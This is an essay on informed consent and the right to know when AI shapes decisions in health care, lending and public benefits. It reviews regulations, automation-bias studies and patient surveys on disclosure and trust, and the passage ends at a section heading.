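# Informed consent and the right to know when AI shapes a decision

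## What does it mean to be told that AI shaped a decision?

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to care, after a clinician has told them what matters to the choice and they have understood it. A right to know is people's broader claim to learn something about decisions that affect them, whether or not anyone needs their agreement. Both ideas are older than artificial intelligence (AI), but they are in dispute again because doctors, lenders and public agencies now use AI systems to help diagnose patients, score loan applicants and assess benefit claimants, often without those people knowing.

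Here are three invented cases. Maria has a chest CT scan. Software marks a spot on her lung, a radiologist reports it as suspicious, and her doctor proposes a biopsy. Tom applies for a car loan. A model scores his application below the lender's cut-off, and the lender's system sends a refusal that no employee has looked at. Denise is disabled and gets 40 hours of home care a week from a public programme. An assessor types her answers to a long questionnaire into a computer, an algorithm puts her in a lower band of need, and an official who sees that band on the screen signs a letter cutting her care to 28 hours.

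If any of them asked to "be told about the AI", they could be asking for different things. Notice means telling a person that an AI system played, or will play, a part in a decision about them. An explanation also covers how or why the system's output led to that person's result. Disclosure can mean either or both. Maria gives consent when she authorises the biopsy. A right to refuse is a claim to a decision made without AI, which is different from turning down the biopsy. A right to contest is a claim to challenge a decision and have someone review it, which is probably what Denise cares about most.

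Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, distinguish explaining how a system reaches conclusions in general from explaining which features drove one prediction. They draw a comparison with laboratory tests, where doctors know the chemistry but cannot explain any individual result. A leaflet on how the lender trained its model would give Tom the general kind of explanation but would not explain his refusal.

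Each of the five can occur without the others. Tom's lender can write that his debts are too high for his income, which may be a good explanation, without mentioning a model. Maria can sign the biopsy form without hearing about the software, though her consent may then not be informed enough. She could also ask, when she registers, that no AI read her images, and the hospital could agree without saying whether it uses any. Denise can appeal without knowing that an algorithm chose her band, though she would then be likely to argue about the wrong thing.

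Large numbers of patients have already been told that AI is in use without being asked to consent to it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 460,000 women through breast screening at 12 German sites. Each site told women that it used AI software. An ethics committee waived informed consent, and radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to read with the AI-supported viewer. So a woman knew that her site used AI, but not whether it had any part in reading her own scan.

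A new Colorado statute separates most of these things on paper. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers lending, health care and public benefits, among other fields, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). An organisation that uses a covered system must give notice beforehand, and a prominent public posting or link is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction does not cover predictions or scores, so Tom could fix a wrong income figure but could not demand a different score. The statute's consumer rights begin after an unfavourable decision,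 and the section on them offers no way to opt out in advance.

### How much the AI does

"AI was used" can describe almost anything. At the low end, AI books appointments or turns scanned forms into text in the background. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's commentary, gives the example of a doctor who asks an AI search tool about current treatment recommendations, shares nothing about the patient, and then treats the patient accordingly. It is hard to say whether that counts as using AI in the patient's care.

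Whether an AI system provides background help or something weightier has legal consequences in Europe. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission tries to distinguish the two with an example from public benefits. In the Commission's view, a system does preparatory work if it gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, but it plays a decisive role if it gives a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, even though a human signs the decision. Denise's band of need looks like the latter.

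Medicine has a finer scale. The American Medical Association (AMA), the US doctors' organisation, maintains a set of codes for medical services, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output:

- Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without deriving a score or offering an interpretation.
- Augmentative software derives something new from its input, such as a risk score, but leaves the conclusion to the clinician.
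- Autonomous software reaches its own interpretation, at one of three levels. At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a physician accepts or rejects it. At Level II the recommended action will go ahead unless somebody uses a reasonable opportunity to stop it. At Level III the software starts the action itself and continues unless a physician intervenes.

"Autonomous" is a slightly misleading label for Level I, where AI informs a doctor who makes the final decision. This is decision support, and AI was used the same way in Maria's scan and, at least formally, in Denise's letter. Only Tom's refusal involved no human, so it is the clearest candidate for what the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, calls a solely automated decision.

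### Whether the output made a difference

Most people who want to know about AI's role in a decision presumably want to know whether it mattered. An AI output has material influence if it made, or could well have made, a difference to the decision. Colorado's definition is similar. It requires the output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome, for instance through a score, ranking or recommendation.

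The question is easy in Tom's case because the score determined the outcome. In Maria's case, the answer depends on what the radiologist would have reported without the mark on the screen. If the radiologist read the unmarked image first and wrote down a view, anyone can compare it with the final report. If the mark was there from the start, even the radiologist can only guess what an unaided reading would have been.

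The order in which people see information affects what they decide. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's output together with the image, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis after seeing its output. The study was small, and the effect was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings.

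The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a harsher result from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so these figures don't estimate error rates in a real clinic. But they do show that a trained person can look at an image, form what feels like a judgement, and mostly repeat the suggestion on the screen.

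Averages like these don't show how much AI influenced an individual case. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a study with nine readers, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but the share did not change among very experienced readers. The same output on the same scan can be decisive for one reader and irrelevant to another, and Maria doesn't know which kind of reader she had.

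The German screening programme shows both situations. Its software had an alert that appeared only after a radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious, so any change the radiologist then made could be traced to the alert. Radiologists saw the alert on 2,233 scans and changed their assessment on 1,077, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues can say that the AI altered the result for each of the 204. The software also tagged scans it rated as clearly unsuspicious "normal", and radiologists could see that tag in their worklist before they opened the image. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, against 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. The tagged scans may simply have been easier, or the tag may have made radiologists hurry, and nobody can tell which explains the time spent on an individual woman's scan.

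The tag even affected scans that the study counted as read without AI. Some radiologists read the "normal" scans in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest, so the AI had already sorted the scans before the "unaided" reading began. The researchers had to change their statistical analysis to correct for this. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a study of decision support in screening, raises the related worry that a radiologist who knows a sorted list contains more cancers than usual may shift their threshold without noticing.

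Regulators have mostly avoided the problem by looking at the type and timing of the output, which they can check, rather than at what the decision-maker was thinking. The European Commission treats software that refines or checks a completed human assessment more leniently than software that recommends an answer before the human has made an assessment, so long as the later check does not replace the human's conclusion. Colorado also requires that the person who reviews a decision after a bad outcome have authority to override it, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". An official who reads Denise's band and signs would fail that test, though it could be hard to prove that this is what happened.

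### What consent is for, and where it fits

Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, set out the elements of consent that the bioethics literature usually lists. A clinician discloses the material information, and the patient understands it, has the capacity to decide, acts voluntarily, and authorises the treatment. Material information is roughly what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant for the decision, not everything the clinician knows.

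People often reduce this list to its first item. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey in which only 26% of US physicians mentioned the patient's permission or agreement when asked what informed consent meant. Most described it as explaining things. But a patient who hears an explanation and stays silent has not authorised anything, and a hospital that puts up a sign about AI in its waiting room has not obtained consent to AI. Beauchamp and Faden also distinguish autonomous authorisation from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. A person gives autonomous authorisation by deliberately permitting something they understand, free of others' control. A signed form can satisfy the institution's rules even if the person who signed it understood very little.

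According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention in a competent adult's body or private sphere is normally wrong without their consent, even if it would help them. Philosophers disagree about why. One answer is that consent protects patients from careless or overconfident doctors, but that doesn't explain why doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a life-saving transfusion. Respect for autonomy explains that case better, but it doesn't easily explain why doctors may not force surgery on a patient who refuses it because of a simple factual mistake, since that refusal isn't autonomous. Other accounts appeal to trust in medicine, the prevention of abuse, or the special relation people have with their own bodies.

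The bodily accounts matter for AI. The encyclopedia compares examining a man's testicles without his consent, which is a serious violation, with looking closely at a mole on his cheek from across the desk, which may not be one. Software that analyses an existing image is physically more like looking at the mole. So Maria clearly must consent to the biopsy, but it is much less obvious that she must also consent to the software.

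Consent fits medical treatment because treatment needs the patient's permission, but a lender doesn't need an applicant's permission to refuse a loan. Tom agreed to apply, and perhaps to a credit check, but not to be turned down. Denise did not agree to lose 12 hours of care either, and if the agency needed her agreement, it could hardly cut anyone's hours. Some medical decisions also don't require the consent of everyone they affect. A hospital can give an organ to the next person on the waiting list without the consent of the patients further down.

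Tom and Denise might consent to the method, AI assessment, even if not to the result, but that consent is only worth something if they can refuse and still get a decision. A claimant who must tick "I agree" before the agency will look at her case is not choosing very freely. A right to refuse, with a human assessor available on the same terms, would make the choice real. Without that, the useful protections for Tom and Denise come after the decision: an explanation good enough to help them find a mistake, and someone with the power to correct it.

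### How many people know

All of this assumes that people have some idea that AI is involved. In US health care most people do not, although most would like to be told. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. In the survey, 16% said that, to the best of their knowledge, a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. People with postgraduate degrees were more likely to say yes than people with a high school education or less (25% against 11%), but about equally likely to be unsure. Among the 16% who knew of some use, only 22% thought they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it, which is between 3% and 4% of all adults.

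Doctors report far more use, though the headline figure includes more than use. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, put the share of physicians who use AI in their practices at 81%. The underlying survey, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels the same 81% "awareness or use". That figure combines the 72% who picked at least one of 17 listed uses with the 9% who were uncertain which uses their practice offered. The press release also compares the 81% with 38% in 2023, when the questionnaire had no option for uncertainty. The better comparison is 38% with 72%, which is still nearly double.

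Most of this use also differs from the kind in Maria's case. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, done by 39% of physicians, followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, at 30%. Assistive diagnosis was less common, at 17%. A patient whose doctor used AI to look up a guideline could answer "no" to Pew's question in good faith.

Subtracting 16 from 81 therefore doesn't show how many patients were not told about AI. Ashoo makes this point about the two surveys and adds a third figure, which measures something different again. In 2024, according to US federal data, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records, for example to estimate which patients are likely to develop sepsis or be readmitted. The AMA asked physicians what they themselves incorporate into their practice and did not check what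 their organisations had deployed. Hospitals install these systems, which run whether or not a doctor would count them as AI they use, so a doctor might not be able to tell Maria about them even if she asked directly.

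## What do patients want to know, and how do they react when told?

Most Americans think Maria's doctor should tell her about the software that marked her scan. In Pew's survey, Yam and colleagues found that 72% of adults consider it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care, while 7% consider it not too or not at all important. When Pew asked about particular tasks, 81% said the provider should tell them about using AI for analysing scans and for making a diagnosis. The share was 72% for taking notes during an appointment, 64% for ordering prescription refills and 56% for scheduling, where a third said they didn't need to know.

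Many people want more than to be told about AI. In the same survey, 63% said they would like more say over whether providers use AI in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. "More say" could mean a veto or just a conversation, so it is hard to tell how many of the 63% would claim a right to refuse.

In the summer of 2023, Platt, Nong and colleagues asked 2,021 US adults how true it was that notification about AI in their care was important to them (*Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2024). About 63% chose "very true", and about 5% did not find it important. The average was 3.39 on a four-point scale, higher than in an earlier survey that used the same scale to ask about notification when others use people's health information (3.15) or biospecimens, such as blood samples (3.13).

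The wish was stronger among people over 60 (3.57) than among those under 30 (3.14), and stronger among White respondents (3.46) than Black respondents (3.21). Pew found a similar racial gap for scans, diagnoses and lab results. The lower numbers are not evidence of indifference. *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use* surveyed 199 people and found that 91% wanted to be notified if anyone used their medical information to build AI tools, though that question was about data rather than their own diagnosis.

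Survey respondents can easily say yes to being told about AI, since neither Pew nor Platt and colleagues asked them to give up part of an appointment or read another form in return. Patients' answers vary more when they have time to discuss the question. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) ran three text-based online focus groups with 42 US patients for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*. Two thirds said it was important for their care team to inform them about every use of AI. In the discussion, though, some wanted to hear about AI in surgery, diagnosis or monitoring but were happy not to hear about scheduling. A few wanted to give consent every time, others thought one broad consent would do, and one wrote "I could not care less" and half expected doctors to use AI without asking.

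Other groups of patients are similarly divided. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a participant discussing radiology said of a finding, "I would want to know if it was found by the AI". Maria's radiology report may leave that out. A heart patient in *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* wanted to know whether everything was good or bad but was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved". Some interviewees in *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers* saw no need to tell patients about AI because they were confident that Britain's National Health Service would have tested any tool it approved.

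The people who gave that last answer don't need to hear about the AI as long as somebody competent has checked it, and they assume somebody has. If that assumption were false, they would presumably want to know.

### What people would want to know about the AI

The patients in Stroud and colleagues' focus groups wanted to know more than a notice could hold: the tool's name and purpose, its manufacturer, its training data, its accuracy, its limits, who oversees it, who can see their data and what it will cost them. A list like this doesn't show which items people would give up, so researchers find that out by making people choose between them.

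*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with 3,000 US adults. Participants imagined having a worrying rash that a booth would photograph and an AI model would initially diagnose. Each participant made six choices, each between two possible visits whose features varied at random. A feature's effect is how much it changes the probability that people choose a visit, compared with a baseline version of that feature and averaged over all the other features.

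The AI's performance had the largest effects on whether people chose a visit. Compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner, AI as good as a general practitioner raised the chance by 19.1 percentage points, AI as good as a specialist by 24.8, and AI better than a specialist by 32.5. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic each added 11.1, and certification by the local hospital added 7.8.

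So the AI's performance seems to matter more to people than having a doctor in the room, but this depends heavily on the baseline. Much of the performance effect comes from people avoiding AI that is worse than a general practitioner. Moving from AI as good as a general practitioner to AI better than a specialist adds 13.4 points (32.5 minus 19.1), which is less than the 18.4 points a clinician adds. Every visit on offer involved AI, so the experiment can't show how many people would have preferred a visit without it.

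Participants preferred AI trained on data representative of the US population to AI they had no training information about. But they were no less likely to choose AI trained on data from disproportionately White, male and wealthy people than AI with no training information, which complicates the design of notices. Perhaps they assume the worst when told nothing about the training data, or perhaps they don't know what to do with the warning.

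In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), Zhu, Stroud and colleagues tested labels that were closer to a real notice. The labels described an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and varied eight pieces of information. Each of 340 US patients compared 16 pairs of labels. The numbers below are percentage-point changes in the probability that patients would trust the app more, or would be more likely to use it.

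| Information on the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval, rather than no mention | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High rather than low accuracy | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| A provider verifies the results, rather than no mention | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care, rather than no mention | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Opt-in rather than opt-out data sharing | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Expert endorsement, rather than no mention | 7.3 | 9.0 |
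| External rather than internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive rather than reactive safety audits | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Regulatory approval matters most for trust here, but in the rash experiment it mattered much less than performance. The two results don't really conflict, because each depends on how different the researchers made the good and bad versions of a feature. In both studies, people respond to evidence that the AI works and that a professional checks it. They respond much less to details of validation and auditing, even though an expert would rely heavily on those details to decide whether the AI works.

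In a second experiment, the same patients read labels one at a time. In 84% of their ratings, they agreed that the label was easy to understand, but nobody tested their understanding, and 78% of those who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree. In 44% of ratings they still had doubts about the device, and in 63% they would seek a second opinion. A good label seems to leave people fairly willing but somewhat wary, which may be about right.

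The labels helped some people more than others. Information about regulatory approval raised the chance of choosing to use the app by 19.9 points among patients with high health literacy and by 5.8 points among those with low health literacy. The line about a provider checking the results, by contrast, had a much larger effect on people who knew little about AI (25.3 points) than on those who knew it well (9.6 points).

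### Reactions to a bare mention of AI

Most notices omit this information and say only that AI is in use. Researchers have studied reactions to these notices mainly through vignette experiments, in which people read hypothetical cases with randomly varied details and say how they would respond.

*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) asked 1,762 US adults in June 2024 to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", a doctor of average experience and expertise. One group read nothing about AI. A second read that Doctor M never uses AI to assess patients or choose their treatment. The other two read that Doctor M uses it moderately or extensively. All three descriptions gave ChatGPT as an example. On a five-point scale, participants rated how likely they were to seek Doctor M's help, and the researchers converted the ratings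 to run from 0 to 1.

The average was 0.63 when the doctor avoided AI, 0.50 with no mention of it, 0.34 with moderate use and 0.30 with extensive use. Trust in the doctor, as a person and as a professional, also fell. The drop was about the same across parties, ages, genders and levels of education, although Chen and Cui had expected Republicans to react more strongly.

Part of this seemingly very large effect is an artefact of the comparison. For their main estimate, Chen and Cui pooled the group that read nothing about AI with the group whose doctor renounced it, so the result combines a penalty for using AI with a reward for avoiding it. A doctor deciding whether to disclose AI use is choosing between telling patients and saying nothing, so the relevant drop is from 0.50 to 0.34 or 0.30. On the original five-point scale, that is between 0.6 and 0.8 of a point.

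The mention of ChatGPT probably made things worse. Maria's radiologist uses software built to find spots on lungs, while Doctor M apparently consults a general-purpose chatbot about symptoms and treatment. Someone who hears that an average doctor does this "extensively" could reasonably wonder what the doctor adds. Chen and Cui also suggest that patients may doubt the judgement of doctors who rely on tools with no clear medical purpose.

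Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, avoided naming a product and found a smaller drop. In January 2025 they showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a fictitious family doctor. The advertisement either didn't mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Willingness to make an appointment, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.61 without AI, 3.32 with administrative AI, 3.16 with diagnostic AI and 3.15 with therapeutic AI. In all three AI versions, people also rated the doctor as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic, by 0.14 to 0.28 points. Reis and colleagues call the effects relatively small.

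The result for administrative AI is odd because Pew's respondents clearly distinguished diagnosis from scheduling when asked what a provider should disclose. A doctor who used AI only for office work still lost 0.29 of a point, and the differences between the three kinds of AI were not statistically significant. Some of this may be due to the advertisement, since doctors advertise what they are proud of, and automated paperwork is a slightly strange thing for a family doctor to be proud of.

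Neither experiment told participants how well the AI performed, so their reactions may not all be algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgment to an algorithm's even where the algorithm does better. Preferring a doctor who works without a tool isn't obviously a bias if all you know about the tool is that it is new and sometimes makes things up. When Bracic and colleagues did describe performance, participants responded to it strongly. Participants also valued a clinician's presence, which is consistent with other studies. Chen and Cui cite a survey by Jutzi and colleagues in which 94% of patients would accept AI assistance in skin cancer screening but only 41% would accept AI alone.

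Experience with AI seems to matter too. In Chen and Cui's data, trust dropped less among people who used AI often. It dropped more among people who said they knew a lot about AI, though this difference could easily be due to chance (P = .08). Chen and Cui suggest that these people may understand the risks better, or may only think they do.

### It matters how the doctor uses the AI

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), a German team, varied both whether the doctor used AI and what the AI did. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, they had people imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In their first experiment, with 489 participants, the doctor used no AI, descriptive AI that highlighted features in retinal images, or diagnostic AI that also suggested a preliminary diagnosis. The doctor always made the final diagnosis.

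Trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 with descriptive AI and 5.28 without AI, a difference that wasn't significant. Trust was lower with diagnostic AI, at 5.00, and people in that group also thought the doctor was less trustworthy and less likely to take their individual circumstances into account. This fits an explanation by Longoni and colleagues, who think people resist medical AI partly because they expect it to overlook what is unusual about them.

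In open-ended answers, participants worried that a suggested diagnosis would sway the doctor, and several asked for the doctor to decide first. So Schaffernak and colleagues tested that in a second experiment with 570 people. In some vignettes the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together. In others the doctor reached and stated a view before looking at the output. These are the average ratings out of 7:

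| The doctor's use of AI | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive, together with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive, after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic, together with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic, after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Trust was lowest when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis together with the images, significantly below all four alternatives. When the doctor judged first, diagnostic AI led to about as much trust as descriptive AI. Descriptive AI led to more trust than no AI, so using AI does not always reduce trust.

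People's instincts about the order are sensible. Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The participants in the German experiments guessed the problem and chose a reasonable remedy, probably without having read about it. Maria's software is closer to the descriptive kind, since it marks a spot and leaves the radiologist to interpret it. She might take the news more calmly if someone explained that than if she heard only "we use AI to diagnose cancer".

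Willingness to follow the advice varied less than trust. In the first experiment, it didn't differ significantly between groups. In the second, people were less willing to follow advice from a doctor who saw the AI's diagnosis together with the images than from a doctor who used descriptive AI, but not significantly less willing than with no AI. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that every vignette ended with a worrying result that needed action, and that most people would act on such a result whatever they thought of the method. They cite a study by Detjen and colleagues in which people trusted AI readings of mammograms less than doctors' readings but were still willing to follow an AI recommendation for a biopsy. People might be less willing to accept an all-clear from AI, because doubting it is the safer course.

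The participants had an average age of about 25, around 70% were women, and most were employees studying part-time, so they are a poor guide to the typical glaucoma patient. Many also misunderstood what they had read. In the second experiment, 81 of 850 respondents couldn't correctly say what the AI had done, and another 108 got the order wrong. Schaffernak and colleagues left these people out of the main analysis, but including them gave much the same results. The researchers had deliberately kept the wording subtle, but the participants had just read four short stories about AI in a study with attention checks, and patients will not read a hospital leaflet that carefully.

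### When AI writes to the patient

Patients can judge a message for themselves, whereas they can't see a doctor's use of AI to read an image. Experiments on messages can therefore separate people's opinions of the text from their opinions of its author.

For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system in late 2023. The members read replies to imaginary messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either a doctor or an AI model had written each reply. Some replies had a line underneath naming a human author, some had one naming an AI author, and some had no such line. The line did not depend on who had written the reply, so the author it named was sometimes wrong.

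People preferred the AI's text, rating it 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But they were less satisfied when the line named AI as the author, by 0.13 points compared with a human name and 0.09 points compared with no line. 78% were satisfied with messages labelled as AI, 82% with messages labelled as human and 81% with unlabelled ones. Cavalier and colleagues had expected the label to matter more for a possible cancer than for a refill, but found no sign that it did.

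*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) found the same two effects, and both were larger. The study used 65 questions posted to a medical forum on Reddit, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 participants read one question and one answer and believed, rightly or wrongly, that either a physician or a chatbot had written it. On a five-point scale for empathy, ChatGPT's answers scored 3.65 when people credited a physician and 3.30 when they credited a chatbot. Physicians' answers scored 2.58 and 2.33 respectively. A false human label therefore added about a third of a point to ChatGPT's score, but correctly labelled chatbot answers still scored 0.72 points higher than correctly labelled physician answers.

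These physicians were answering strangers on the internet, and coders who didn't know who had written what found their answers much more hurried. AI text isn't always rated higher. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, emergency eye patients compared a clinician's and an AI's explanation for their discharge without knowing which was which. They found the clinician's more empathic, by 0.33 of a point out of 5, and trusted the two about equally. The effect of the label looks more robust. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports that in nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, 6,282 people found identical AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had sent them.

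Cavalier and colleagues still favour disclosure, although a hospital could conclude from these results that patients are happiest with AI text signed by a doctor. Their reasons are that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from and that disclosure lowered satisfaction only slightly. They also asked participants to rank five disclosure statements. The favourite, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It doesn't mention AI, and it credits the doctor with the writing, which is hardly true if Dr. T. only skimmed a draft and pressed send.

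### When people find out for themselves

So far, staying silent about AI has looked like the better way for a doctor to keep patients' trust, but it also carries the risk that patients will find out.

Most of the evidence on how people react to discovering AI use comes from outside medicine. Schilke and Reimann, in *The transparency dilemma*, report 13 experiments with professors, supervisors, analysts, investment funds and others who used AI in their work. Those who disclosed it were trusted less than those who said nothing, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Those exposed by a third party were trusted even less. Trust still declined when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann also found that the loss of trust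 was smaller, but didn't disappear, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

This is an argument for honesty only if discovery is likely enough. Suppose disclosure reduces trust by *d*, exposure reduces it by *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. Silence then reduces trust by *p* × *e* on average, so disclosure preserves more trust when *p* is greater than *d*/*e*. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure, the chance of exposure has to be above one half. For a single scan, it is probably far lower. In *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, three ophthalmologists who had used AI in practice said it ran in the background and their patients were unaware of it.

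The odds of being found out are different for a hospital, because it treats many thousands of patients over many years. One news story can reach all of them, so if one case of undisclosed AI use is exposed, the hospital could lose the trust even of people whose own scans were not analysed by AI. New notice laws should also make it easier for people to find out that AI was used. But this is extrapolation, since the experiments measured reactions to one imagined person or organisation at a time.

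There is much less medical evidence on how patients react when they discover that AI was involved. *Generative AI as Third Agent* mentions a patient who was disappointed to discover that she had been talking to a chatbot and not a human provider. It also describes an experiment on ordinary online chat, in which people judged their partner less cooperative when they thought the partner was using AI-generated replies. Suspicion alone had this effect, which is a problem for doctors who write their own messages in a smooth and patient style, because some of their patients may already suspect them of using AI.

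### Strangers and familiar doctors

Patients who talk at length about their own doctors are much more relaxed about AI than these experiments suggest. Most participants in Stroud and colleagues' focus groups said that their opinion of their provider wouldn't change if the provider used AI. Some would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology. One said that their opinion rested on personal interaction, the doctor's knowledge of their medical history and trust built over years. Men interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, at a hospital that used such tools, also based their trust on earlier good experiences with health care.

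The difference in relationship could explain a lot of this. Participants have no history with Doctor M. Schaffernak and colleagues set their vignettes in a new clinic, or had the regular doctor on leave, so that participants' feelings about their own doctors wouldn't affect the answers. That is good experimental practice, but it removes the relationship patients say they rely on most. Patients know little else about a stranger, so learning that the doctor uses AI may affect their judgment more than it would with a doctor they have known for ten years.

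But the focus groups have their own weaknesses. They asked people to predict whether their opinion would change, and people are not very good at that. Saying you would think less of your doctor also sounds ungracious. In a vignette experiment, nobody has to admit to a change of mind, because each person rates one doctor and the researchers compare groups. Stroud and colleagues' participants were also volunteers from a research registry, and 34 of the 42 had at least a bachelor's degree. The discussions took place in late 2022, when few patients had used ChatGPT.

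Trust in a doctor doesn't automatically extend to the doctor's AI either. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 men with localised prostate cancer at a Belgian hospital. While 86% trusted health care institutions, only 45% were willing to use AI tools in their own diagnosis, 45% were uncertain and 10% were unwilling. In interviews, patients insisted that a physician must remain responsible. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. By contrast, *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians* found that men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer rather than treating it trusted AI less than physicians but were quite willing to take its recommendations into account. So we can't tell from a fall in trust on a questionnaire how many patients would refuse a scan,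 switch doctors or ignore advice.

The experiments measure intentions, and participants can easily give a fictitious family doctor a lower rating. In many places, finding a new doctor takes a lot of effort, and a patient with a suspicious spot on her lung may not want to start looking. Fewer patients would probably leave than the ratings suggest, although a count of departures would miss those who stay but tell their doctor less.

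A last difficulty is that participants who are told nothing about AI fill in what the vignette leaves out. Cavalier and colleagues found no difference between messages labeled as human-written and messages with no label, which suggests that people assumed a human author. Many patients wouldn't think of AI unprompted. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports that 43% of respondents at a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who have few other options, had heard of AI for diagnosing disease, though only 5% of those invited responded. If people assume there is no AI, these experiments partly measure their surprise at learning otherwise, and that part of the effect should shrink as AI becomes ordinary. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

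Some people in Chen and Cui's study may already have stopped assuming that doctors work without AI. Those who read nothing about AI rated Doctor M 0.50, while those who read that he avoided it rated him 0.63. The ratings should have been about the same if everyone in the first group had pictured a doctor who didn't use AI. Either some of them suspected that he did, or the explicit promise to avoid it made him look better in itself. If it was suspicion, doctors who say nothing about AI already suffer part of the drop in ratings that disclosure would cause.

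## Do people have a moral claim to know?

Most patients want to know when AI is used in their care, but that doesn't prove that doctors have a duty to tell them. Patients might also like to know how their surgeon did in medical school, but few people think a surgeon wrongs them by not saying. The disclosure thesis claims that clinicians are ethically obligated to tell patients when they use AI. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, calls this the received view among ethicists and rejects it. He quotes Ursin and colleagues, who think that silence "may amount to a form of deceit".

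Hatherley finds four arguments for the thesis, which appeal to risk, materiality, autonomy and patients' rights, and he thinks all of them fail. His conclusion covers only decision support, not surgical robots, and only "locked" systems, which no longer learn from new data once they are in use. He also asks only whether it is wrong not to tell patients, and he doesn't deny that telling them might be wiser or kinder.

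### Risks that come with the software

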